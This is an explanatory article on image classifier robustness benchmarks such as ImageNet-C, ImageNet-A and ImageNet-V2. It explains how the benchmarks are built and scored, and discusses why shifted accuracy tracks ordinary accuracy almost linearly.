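# Do image robustness benchmarks measure safety or general capability?

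## The shifted image tests and how they are scored

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a photograph. Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled photos. Image robustness benchmarks test these classifiers on pictures chosen or altered to differ from the training photos. Some use blurred or noisy copies of ordinary photos, others use sketches or objects at odd angles, and one uses photos that an earlier classifier got wrong. Most of the well-known benchmarks date from 2019 and 2020. Researchers use the scores to compare classifiers and as evidence of how far to trust them outside the laboratory.

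### ImageNet and the held-out test

Nearly all of this work starts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that made it the standard test of object recognition. The organisers gathered photos from Flickr and other search engines, and human workers labelled them. Each photo in the classification task has one true label out of 1,000 categories. Contestants trained their programs on the labelled photos and then ran them on new photos whose labels the organisers withheld. Outside the contest, most papers report results on the validation set, a separate batch of 50,000 labelled photos, 50 for each category. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of photos for which the program's first guess is the true label, and the error rate is the remaining share.

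Networks are tested on photos that were not used in training because they can do well on their training photos by memorising them. Users want to know how often a network will be wrong on future pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) formalises this as the probability that the classifier's answer $f(x)$ differs from the true label $y$, where the labelled pictures $(x, y)$ are assumed to come from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can compute that probability directly, so researchers estimate it by measuring the error on a finite held-out sample. With 10,000 photos, the 95% confidence interval is at most one percentage point either way, so luck in the sampling matters little.

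The estimate is reliable only for pictures that also come from $\mathcal{D}$, and pictures outside the laboratory often don't. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. People tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can separate the two quite well by looking at the background and ignoring the shell and feet. A held-out test won't reveal this, because its photos follow the same pattern. But the classifier is likely to mistake a tortoise in the water for a turtle.

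A distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the training data and the data in a test or in actual use. Ordinary accuracy is accuracy on held-out photos from the training distribution, and shifted accuracy is accuracy on a test set from a different distribution.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, produced their shift with software. They took the ImageNet validation photos and damaged them in 15 ways:

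- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of these corruptions imitate problems that occur with real cameras. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Each corruption has five levels of severity, from barely visible to extreme, so every photo has 75 damaged versions and the full set contains 3.75 million images. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the damage between photos, so the fog in one differs from the fog in another. They call the property being tested corruption robustness and define it as average accuracy over corruptions that a camera might plausibly encounter.

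Under the test's rules, developers may train a network on any ordinary photos, including cropped and mirrored copies, but they should not train it on the 15 corruptions, and should say so if they do. Earlier experiments had found that a network trained on one type of blur did not learn to cope with other types, so a high score from such training would overstate how well the network handles damage in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), which is presumably why counts differ between papers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which uses ImageNet-C, counts 19 corruptions.

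The fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C don't cover every way an image can be degraded, and several groups have since built successors. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, list one with ten corruptions chosen to look as different as possible from the originals, and another that accounts for the scene's three-dimensional layout. ImageNet-C and its scoring rule remain the common reference.

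### The mean corruption error

The scoring rule takes some care to read. Write $E_c(f, s)$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the five error rates for a corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012. The result is the corruption error (CE). Averaging it over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error, or mCE:

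$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{E_c(f,1) + E_c(f,2) + \dots + E_c(f,5)}{E_c(\text{AlexNet},1) + E_c(\text{AlexNet},2) + \dots + E_c(\text{AlexNet},5)}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c(f)$$

Papers usually print both as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Take fog, and two later networks: VGG-11, which has 11 layers, and ResNet-50, which has 50. AlexNet's error rate in fog, averaged over the five severities, is 81.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich report a corruption error for fog of 84 for VGG-11 and 66 for ResNet-50. Multiplying back gives the networks' own error rates: 0.84 × 81.9 is about 68.8%, and 0.66 × 81.9 is about 54.1%. (The published ratios are whole numbers, so these could be off by up to 0.4 points.)

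| | AlexNet | VGG-11 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on undamaged photos | 43.5% | 31.0% | 23.9% |
| Average error in fog | 81.9% | about 68.8% | about 54.1% |
| Corruption error for fog | 100 | 84 | 66 |
| mCE over all 15 corruptions | 100.0 | 93.5 | 76.7 |

ResNet-50 misclassifies a little over half of the foggy photos, and its fog score is 66 because AlexNet misclassifies more than four fifths of them. An mCE of 76.7 means that the ratio of ResNet-50's errors to AlexNet's averages about three quarters, not that ResNet-50 misclassifies 76.7% of damaged photos.

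Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's to put corruptions of quite different difficulty on a common scale. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under changed brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise. Cutting a network's error by one percentage point therefore lowers its corruption error by about 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise, so an improvement on an easy corruption counts for more than an equal one on a hard corruption. The choice of reference network changes these weights and could in principle reorder two networks with close scores. As far as comparability goes, Hendrycks and Dietterich are right that any reference network would do, including an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is just the average error rate.

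The mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, even though the definition of corruption robustness takes into account how often each one occurs in the real world. Frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression, which most cameras and websites apply to every picture they handle. The mCE therefore does not predict the error rate in any particular use.

A network can score above 100. SqueezeNet, a small network, makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged photos (41.8% against 43.5%) but has an mCE of 104.4. Its corruption error is especially high on JPEG compression, at 134.

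### ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A by collecting ordinary photos that a classifier gets wrong, rather than by damaging photos with software.

The researchers first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories so that a mistake among them would be glaring, like labeling a Persian cat a candle, rather than minor, like confusing two similar breeds of terrier. They then downloaded a large number of photos in these categories from sources including Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website where users upload and label pictures of animals. To filter the photos, they ran ten crops of each one through two ResNet-50 networks, which stayed fixed throughout. They removed a photo if any crop received the correct label or if either network gave the correct label more than 15% confidence.

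Some confusions turned up too often, such as Persian cats that the networks labelled as lynxes, so the team allowed each confusion at most 15 times on the shortlist. People then went through the shortlist by hand and kept only clear photos that fitted a single category. The finished set has 7,500 images. Of 81,413 dragonfly photos, 8,925 passed the filter, 1,452 made the shortlist and 80 ended up in the test, about one in a thousand. The team could have picked hundreds more dragonfly photos with more time.

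ImageNet-A is scored by top-1 accuracy, without normalizing against a reference network. Ordinary classifiers are right at least 90% of the time on the usual ImageNet photos of the same 200 categories. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch was right 2.17% of the time on ImageNet-A. They estimated human accuracy at about 90%, based on their own graduate students.

A ResNet-50 was bound to do badly because the filter had removed every photo that two very similar networks could label, so its 2.17% is less alarming than it looks. But DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, which have different designs and played no part in the filtering, also get about 2%, so the photos must exploit weaknesses that many classifiers share. The team's examples suggest that some of these weaknesses are associations, such as hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. Still, the test's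 difficulty is set relative to one network design, which affects how scores change as ordinary accuracy rises.

### Synthetic shifts, natural shifts and attacks

Four other test sets appear often in this literature. Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 by repeating the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as they could, gathering 10,000 new photos. For ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had workers photograph objects in their own homes with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It contains 50,000 photos in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet categories as paintings, toys, embroidery, tattoos and the like. ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 per category, which Wang and colleagues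 found through Google image searches.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the standard way to sort these tests. A shift is synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness, and natural if the test uses only unmodified images. ImageNet-C is synthetic. ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are natural, although Taori and colleagues put ImageNet-A in a separate class, "adversarially filtered", because of how its makers chose the photos. They did not test ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, but both would also count as natural under their definition, which covers unmodified pictures of artwork, such as an embroidered dog.

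The distinction matters because synthetic tests are easy to make and control, while the shifts that a classifier meets in use are mostly natural. Taori and colleagues found that success on synthetic tests often carries over little or not at all to natural shifts. The paper that introduced ImageNet-R reports a result that differs at least in part. On 1,000 naturally blurry photos from Flickr, performance tracked performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blur. The two findings are compatible because real blur is about as close to a synthetic corruption as a natural shift can get, so the blur result is weak evidence about unfamiliar viewpoints or backgrounds.

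Gradient-based attacks also count as synthetic shifts, but they are tailored to the network being tested. An attacker with access to the network computes how its error would change with each pixel, nudges all the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this within a limit on the total change. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, reports that the customary limit is 8/255, so each colour value may move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The attack changes the network's answer while the picture still looks much the same to a person.

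ImageNet-C applies the same corruptions, such as fog, to test every classifier, whereas an attack is tailored to one classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe ImageNet-C as measuring average-case performance over a set of corruptions, and attacks as measuring worst-case performance under small changes to an image. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. The word "adversarial" can be confusing because it is used for both attacks and natural adversarial examples, such as the photos in ImageNet-A. Those photos were selected by a filter and were not altered.

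### A better score and a safer classifier

Hendrycks and Dietterich presented ImageNet-C as a way to tell which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. Cars drive in fog, and a classifier that errs on 54% of foggy photos is a better choice for them than one that errs on 69%.

But ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors than VGG-11 on clear photos (23.9% against 31.0%), and we would expect a better classifier to recognise more things in fog too. The mCE does not separate robustness to image damage from general accuracy, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative mCE that first subtracts each network's error on undamaged photos. If a better score on a shifted test mostly reflects a better classifier, it is unclear whether the score is a safety result.

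## Shifted accuracy rises in step with ordinary accuracy

Researchers discovered how closely the two accuracies move together while checking whether classifiers had overfitted to popular test sets. By 2018 the field had been using the same few test sets for almost ten years. People tried many designs and published the ones that scored well, so the published classifiers might have become good at those particular test photos rather than at recognising objects. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by building a new test set and running existing classifiers on it. A year later they did the same for ImageNet.

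### Two rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as airplane, cat and truck. Its makers took the pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords. They left many pictures under the same keywords unused, so Recht and colleagues could build a new test set from the same source. Recht's team traced every CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword and filled the new set in the same proportions. The most common keyword among the airplanes is "stealth bomber", for example, so a set full of airliners would have differed from the original. One author picked about 9,000 candidates, following the original labellers' instructions, and a second author threw out the unclear ones. The team also removed near-duplicates of the old pictures and ran no classifier on the new ones until the set was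 complete. The new set, called CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 pictures.

For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues collected 208,145 candidate photos from Flickr, mainly from the year after ImageNet's own collection ended. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, viewed grids of 48 photos and selected those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each photo, and the share who selected it is the photo's selection frequency. The grids also included photos from the original validation set, so the researchers knew how often the same workers selected the old photos. For each category, they drew ten new photos with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the old photos, then checked all 10,000 by eye.

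Every classifier did worse on the new pictures. On CIFAR-10.1, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, with widely used networks dropping from about 93% to about 85%. On ImageNet-V2, most classifiers lost between 11 and 14 points. The best one, PNASNet, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, slightly below the score of a version of the much older VGG-19 on the original photos.

The ranking barely changed, though. None of the 34 classifiers in the 2019 CIFAR-10 comparison moved by more than four places, and AlexNet came 64th on both ImageNet tests. Recht and colleagues could summarise each comparison with a straight line, where $a$ is accuracy in per cent:

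$$\text{CIFAR-10.1:}\quad a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad\qquad \text{ImageNet-V2:}\quad a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

The 2018 paper tested 30 classifiers and found a slope of 1.62 for CIFAR-10. The slopes for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are both above 1, so better classifiers lose less accuracy on the new test. On ImageNet, ten more points on the old test go with about eleven more on the new one.

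This counts against the overfitting theory. If designers had gradually fitted their networks to the old test photos, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, and the line should have flattened towards the top. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have lowered every classifier's accuracy by the same amount, which their experiment can't detect.

They also checked several more ordinary explanations for the drop. Sampling error is too small to explain it. Near-duplicates make up about 8% of the old CIFAR-10 test set, but they inflate the old scores by less than a point. Retuning one network's settings raised its score on the new test set from 85.3% to 85.8%.

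Accuracy depended heavily on selection frequency. Recht and colleagues assembled two further versions of ImageNet-V2 from the same pool, using photos that more of the workers had selected. With an average selection frequency of 0.73, as in the main version, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. At 0.85 it fell by 3.2 points, and at 0.93 it rose by 2.1. The researchers had checked the labels on all the photos, so a seemingly minor choice about how much agreement to require shifted the average score by about 14 points. Selection frequency can't fully explain the drop, because the original validation photos average 0.71 and should by this measure be the hardest of all. But the accuracies lie close to a straight line in all three versions, so the choice of photos changed the classifiers' scores and had little effect on their order.

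### The probit scale

A rebuilt test set is a very mild shift, and the same group had built both of these. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how far the pattern extends. They trained many models on data from one distribution, then tested each on held-out data from that distribution and on data from a second one. They plotted each model as a point, with ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. The study covered more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 evaluations, many of which used networks saved partway through training. The points form a near-straight line, which is called the linear trend.

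Miller and colleagues don't plot the raw percentages. They first apply the probit transform, which turns a percentage into a position under the bell curve. Take a standard normal curve and shade the area under it from the left until the shaded share equals the accuracy. The probit is the point on the horizontal axis where the shading stops, counted in standard deviations from the middle. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 97.7% becomes 2, and anything below 50% becomes negative. The usual symbol is $\Phi^{-1}$, because $\Phi$ stands for the shaded area, and the linear trend is then

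$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = u\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) + v$$

with one pair of numbers $u$ and $v$ for each pair of test sets.

The conversion can be done with just a printed table of the normal curve. AlexNet's ordinary accuracy is 56.5%. The table lists an area of 0.5636 at 0.16 and 0.5675 at 0.17, so AlexNet's probit is a little over 0.16. PNASNet's ordinary accuracy is 82.9%, and the table lists 0.8289 at 0.95, so its probit is about 0.95. The same steps give the remaining entries below. The third row is for Fisher vectors, a method from before neural networks became dominant.

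| | ImageNet | Probit | ImageNet-V2 | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.95 | 72.2% | 0.59 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.16 | 44.0% | −0.15 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | −0.38 | 24.1% | −0.70 |

Fisher vectors score 24.1% on ImageNet-V2. A straight line through the raw scores of PNASNet and AlexNet predicts 21.1% for them, while a straight line through the probits of those scores predicts 25.3%, which is closer.

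The line bends when raw accuracies are plotted because accuracy has a floor and a ceiling. The CIFAR-10 formula above predicts 0% accuracy on the new test for a classifier with 43% on the old one, and negative accuracy for anything worse, yet random guessing among ten categories gets about 10% on either test. The formula works only because all 34 classifiers scored between 83% and 98% on the old test. At the top of the scale, a classifier at 98% can gain only two more points. The probit transform compensates by stretching both ends of the scale, so that going from 89% to 99% covers more than four times the distance of going from 50% to 60%.

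The transform does not create the pattern, since the line fits almost as well without it. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. For ImageNet-V2 and for CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuild of CIFAR-10 with different annotators, Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 with raw percentages and 1.0, after rounding, with probits. The logit, a similar transform, fits equally well.

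### How good the fits are

These are some of the fits on the probit scale:

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same categories, photos from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
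| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Other wildlife cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Other wildlife cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite result is perhaps the most impressive, because the shift comes from a practical use and is fairly large. The models classify the building or land use in each picture as one of 62 types. Their shifted score is their accuracy in the world region where they do worst, usually Africa. The shifted pictures are also several years newer, yet the ordinary score still predicts the shifted score closely.

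The wildlife result is weaker. The models identify the animal in photos from automatic cameras, and the shifted test uses photos from 48 cameras not used in training. Miller and colleagues score this task by macro F1, which balances missed animals against false alarms for each species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Many species have ten or fewer test photos, which makes the scores noisy. Noise probably explains some of the scatter among the networks trained from scratch, but an R² of 0.536 supports only a loose upward trend. Some other shifts in the same study, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, give no usable linear fit.

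Even the best R² values can hide small differences between models. They come from models that range from very poor to excellent, so an error of a point or two barely affects them. Developers often compare networks that are much closer in accuracy. In the 2019 comparison, a ShakeDrop network scored 96.9% on the old CIFAR-10 test and a Shake-Shake network scored 96.6%. On the new pictures they scored 92.3% and 89.8%, a difference of 2.5 points where the line predicts half a point. Chance may explain part of that, since there were only 2,000 new pictures. But Recht and colleagues had noticed in 2018 that a training technique called Cutout helped more on the new pictures than expected. It added 0.12 points to one network's old score and about 1.5 to its new one. Some small deviations from the line may therefore be real.

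### What leaves a model on the line

The design of the model makes little difference to this pattern. In the CIFAR-10 comparisons, Miller and colleagues tested modern neural networks and much older methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which gives a picture the label of the training pictures most like it. The older methods are far less accurate, but they fall on the same line.

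Miller and colleagues then varied the training of three kinds of model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. First they changed the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the number of layers or the size of each learning step. They also tested networks after each of 350 passes through the training data. Finally, they trained on random portions of the data, from 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 pictures. These changes had a large effect on ordinary accuracy, and each time shifted accuracy changed with it along the existing line, with an R² of 0.99. They got the same result with CINIC-10, artificial fog and the satellite images, although the fit was looser (still above 0.91) for the satellite score in the worst region.

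So a large network stopped early in training and a small one trained to the end will have about the same shifted accuracy if their ordinary accuracy is the same. The extra pictures in these experiments came from the same source as the rest. Data from elsewhere can have a different effect, as the two wildlife rows suggest.

Training against attacks didn't help with this mild natural shift either, at least in the one case that Recht and colleagues tried. They took a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained to withstand gradient-based attacks, which ordinary networks can't do, and ran it on the new pictures. Its score fell almost exactly on the line.

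A test like ImageNet-V2 therefore adds very little to the ordinary score when the models being compared share their training data. A developer who reports a five-point gain on ImageNet-V2 has most likely gained about as much on the ordinary test.

### The loss is predictable but real

Taori and colleagues tested 78 ImageNet classifiers that had no special robustness training, and all of them were less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet. A line fitted to the two sets of scores has an R² of 1.00 after rounding, so a developer can predict the drop from a classifier's ordinary accuracy. Users still face the extra errors, though. Someone who relies on PNASNet's ordinary score expects about 17 errors in 100 photos and gets 28 on ImageNet-V2.

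The drop may be partly the fault of the test, because the new photos may have less clear objects or more wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) screened ImageNet-V2 for photos on which classifiers fail. On those photos, 36 other classifiers scored 23%, but they scored 45% on the subset whose labels held up when people relabelled them. Wrong labels are evidently more common among the photos that look hardest.

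The best answer to the objection comes from testing people. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent about a year doing this for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They began with the labels, because many photos have more than one right answer. A photo of a desk with a laptop on it, for example, could be labeled "desk" or "laptop". Three of the researchers reviewed every distinct answer that 72 classifiers had given on some 40,000 photos and marked each one right or wrong. They found more than one correct label for 18% of the ImageNet validation photos. Under the new scoring, any correct answer counts, even if it differs from the official label.

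Five people then studied ImageNet's 1,000 categories and labelled 2,000 photos over 28 days. Half came from the original validation set and half from ImageNet-V2, in shuffled order. The five scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on the original photos. On the new ones, four scored less than one point lower and the fifth scored half a point higher. The classifiers lost 5 to 8 points under the same lenient scoring.

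All five labellers helped write the paper, and three had reviewed the same photos in the earlier stage, then avoided them for six months. The two who had never seen the photos maintained their accuracy just as well. A thousand photos from each set is too few to exclude a small drop in human accuracy, but a 5-point drop for all five people is hard to reconcile with these results.

People being better at the task in general doesn't explain the difference either. The weakest of the five scored 91.9% on the old photos, below the 93.6% of a strong network called AdvProp, but 91.1% on the new photos, above AdvProp's 88.3%. Recht and colleagues had seen a hint of the same thing with CIFAR-10. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures in the old and new tests that were hardest for classifiers, and did slightly better on the new ones.

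The ImageNet-V2 photos are thus harder than the original ImageNet photos for the networks, but not for people. Shankar and colleagues take the human scores as proof that a classifier can be equally accurate on both tests, though none of the networks they tested was, including one trained on a billion Instagram photos.

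## Why the relation is nearly linear, and where it fails

Theorists had long studied how much accuracy a classifier can lose under a distribution shift, but their results gave no reason to expect a straight line. Miller and colleagues summarise the standard guarantees in one inequality. For a classifier $f$ trained on a distribution $D$ and tested on another distribution $D'$,

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

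where $d$ is a distance between the two distributions. A common choice is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. "The classifier is right" is one such event. So if no event is more than 15 percentage points likelier under one distribution than under the other, accuracy can't change by more than 15 points.

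The inequality only limits the gap between the two accuracies. Most classifiers lost between 11 and 14 points on ImageNet-V2, so $d$ has to be about 0.14 or more. If $d$ is 0.14, a classifier with 80% on the old test could score anything from 66% to 94% on the new one, and two classifiers with equal ordinary accuracy could end up 28 points apart. The bound gives a precise prediction only when $d$ is close to zero, and then the two accuracies are nearly equal. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy on the old test predicts accuracy on the new one almost exactly, even though the two are far from equal.

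### Two Gaussian clouds

Miller and colleagues offer a candidate explanation based on a much simpler world than real photos. Each picture is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and belongs to one of two equally common classes, $y = 1$ or $y = -1$. Pictures in the first class scatter around a centre $\mu$ and pictures in the second around $-\mu$. The scatter follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift then changes the centre and the spread:

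$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

An $\alpha$ below 1 moves the two centres closer together, which makes the classes harder to tell apart, and a $\gamma$ above 1 spreads the pictures out more. The centre also moves a distance $\beta$ in a randomly chosen direction $\Delta$.

The classifiers in this world are linear. Each one multiplies the $d$ numbers by its own weights $\theta$, adds up the results and answers 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. For pictures in the first class, the sum has mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the length of $\theta$. The accuracy is the chance that the sum falls on the correct side of zero, which is $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$. The probit transform undoes $\Phi$, and repeating the calculation with $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ gives

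$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the shift direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this cosine is close to zero, typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$. Miller and colleagues' theorem puts a limit on it. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

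$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Take $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, so the centres move closer and the spread stays the same. Each probit shrinks to 0.7 of its old value:

| Ordinary accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2.05 | 1.44 | 92.5% |
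| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.37 | 64.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The error term shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and 95% confidence, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy could score between about 78% and 85% in 100 dimensions. In 100,000 dimensions, its score would be within about 0.1 percentage points of 81.5%. Miller and colleagues simulated the model in 100,000 dimensions with these values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Their linear classifiers fell on the predicted line, and so did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

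The result depends on the shift direction being independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows $\theta$ chooses $\Delta$ to point directly against it, the cosine is −1 in any number of dimensions, and the classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 65% instead of 81.5%. Other classifiers with 90% accuracy lose different amounts depending on how closely their weights resemble $\theta$, so the points scatter. Gradient-based attacks choose $\Delta$ in this way, which fits the observation that classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can differ widely under attack. Training on outside data that contain information about $\Delta$ can also break independence, but in a way that helps the model.

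Even without an adversary, it is easy to build a classifier that is off the line. Miller and colleagues suggest one that uses a good model part of the time and guesses otherwise. If it uses the 98% model from the table for half the pictures and flips a coin for the rest, it scores 74% on the ordinary test and about 71% on the shifted one, where the line predicts 67%. This classifier is above the line but useless, because guessing lowers its scores on both tests.

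The Gaussian model is a proof that such lines can arise, but it only partly matches real data. Its line passes through 50% on both axes, while AlexNet's accuracy is above 50% on ImageNet and below 50% on ImageNet-V2. Miller and colleagues say they were looking for a simple setting with some of the same behaviour and did not mean to describe real images.

### Classifiers that fail on the same photos

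A second explanation starts from the mistakes of real classifiers. In 2018, Recht and colleagues suggested, as an illustration only, that a line appears naturally if a test set mixes easy and hard pictures and the mixture changes slightly. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) worked out a more general version.

Image classifiers tend to fail on the same photos. If two classifiers were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would be both right or both wrong on 62.5% of photos. For real ImageNet classifiers, this rate is about 25 percentage points higher than it would be if their mistakes were independent. Mania and Sra measure this similarity with the dominance probability, the chance that the weaker of two classifiers gets a photo right and the stronger gets it wrong. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers,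 this probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. It would be 18% for independent classifiers with accuracies of 60% and 70%.

Suppose the dominance probability were exactly zero and three classifiers had accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. All three would get the same 60% of photos right, the two better ones would also get a further 10% right, and only the best would get another 10% right. These two 10% bands may be more or less common in a new test set. If both change by a similar factor, the gaps between the three accuracies stay about equal to each other and the three points stay close to a line. The share of photos that all three get right, or that all three get wrong, can change by any amount because this moves all three scores together, so accuracy can fall a long way while the points stay close to a line.

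Mania and Sra measured how much the bands change. For every set of three classifiers, they compared how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurred on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, leaving out the all-right and all-wrong patterns. The frequencies fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, give or take less than one percentage point. For perfectly ordered classifiers, a shift of this size can move the middle one in the example at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two.

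Neither consistently ordered classifiers nor a mild shift is enough by itself to keep the relation nearly linear. Mania and Sra show this with two invented cases. In the first, each classifier gets right every photo that a weaker one does, but the shift is large, and the photos that only the two better classifiers get right grow from 10% of the test to 40%. The accuracies go from 60%, 70% and 80% to 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle classifier 20 points above the line through the other two. In the second, the shift is as mild as ImageNet-V2's, but the classifiers err independently. Their accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle classifier is the worst of the three and falls 16 points below the line.

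This argument explains only part of the regularity, because its guarantee of 5.5 points is much looser than the real fit and real classifiers are not perfectly ordered. It also doesn't explain why networks with different designs fail on the same photos. But it implies that a classifier can leave the line by a useful amount only if it succeeds on photos that equally accurate classifiers get wrong and that are more common after the shift.

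### Plain noise and tissue slides

The Gaussian model assumes that the data scatter equally in every direction, but photos vary a lot in overall brightness and much less in fine grain, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The covariance describes how much the data vary in each direction and which numbers vary together.

Suppose one classifier relies on a feature whose two class centres are at 4 and −4 with a standard deviation of 4, and another relies on a feature with centres at 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Both have 84% ordinary accuracy. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 83% and the second's to 76%. If the noise had instead equalled each feature's own standard deviation, both would have dropped to 76%.

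Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on models trained on CIFAR-10 by adding two kinds of Gaussian noise to the test pictures. The linear fit had an R² of only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 pictures. The network designs and training were the same, so the difference must come from the shift. This is good evidence for the covariance account of this corruption, although Miller and colleagues can't yet predict which shifts will give a line. They also noticed that each corruption gives a more regular trend on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version, but they don't explain why.

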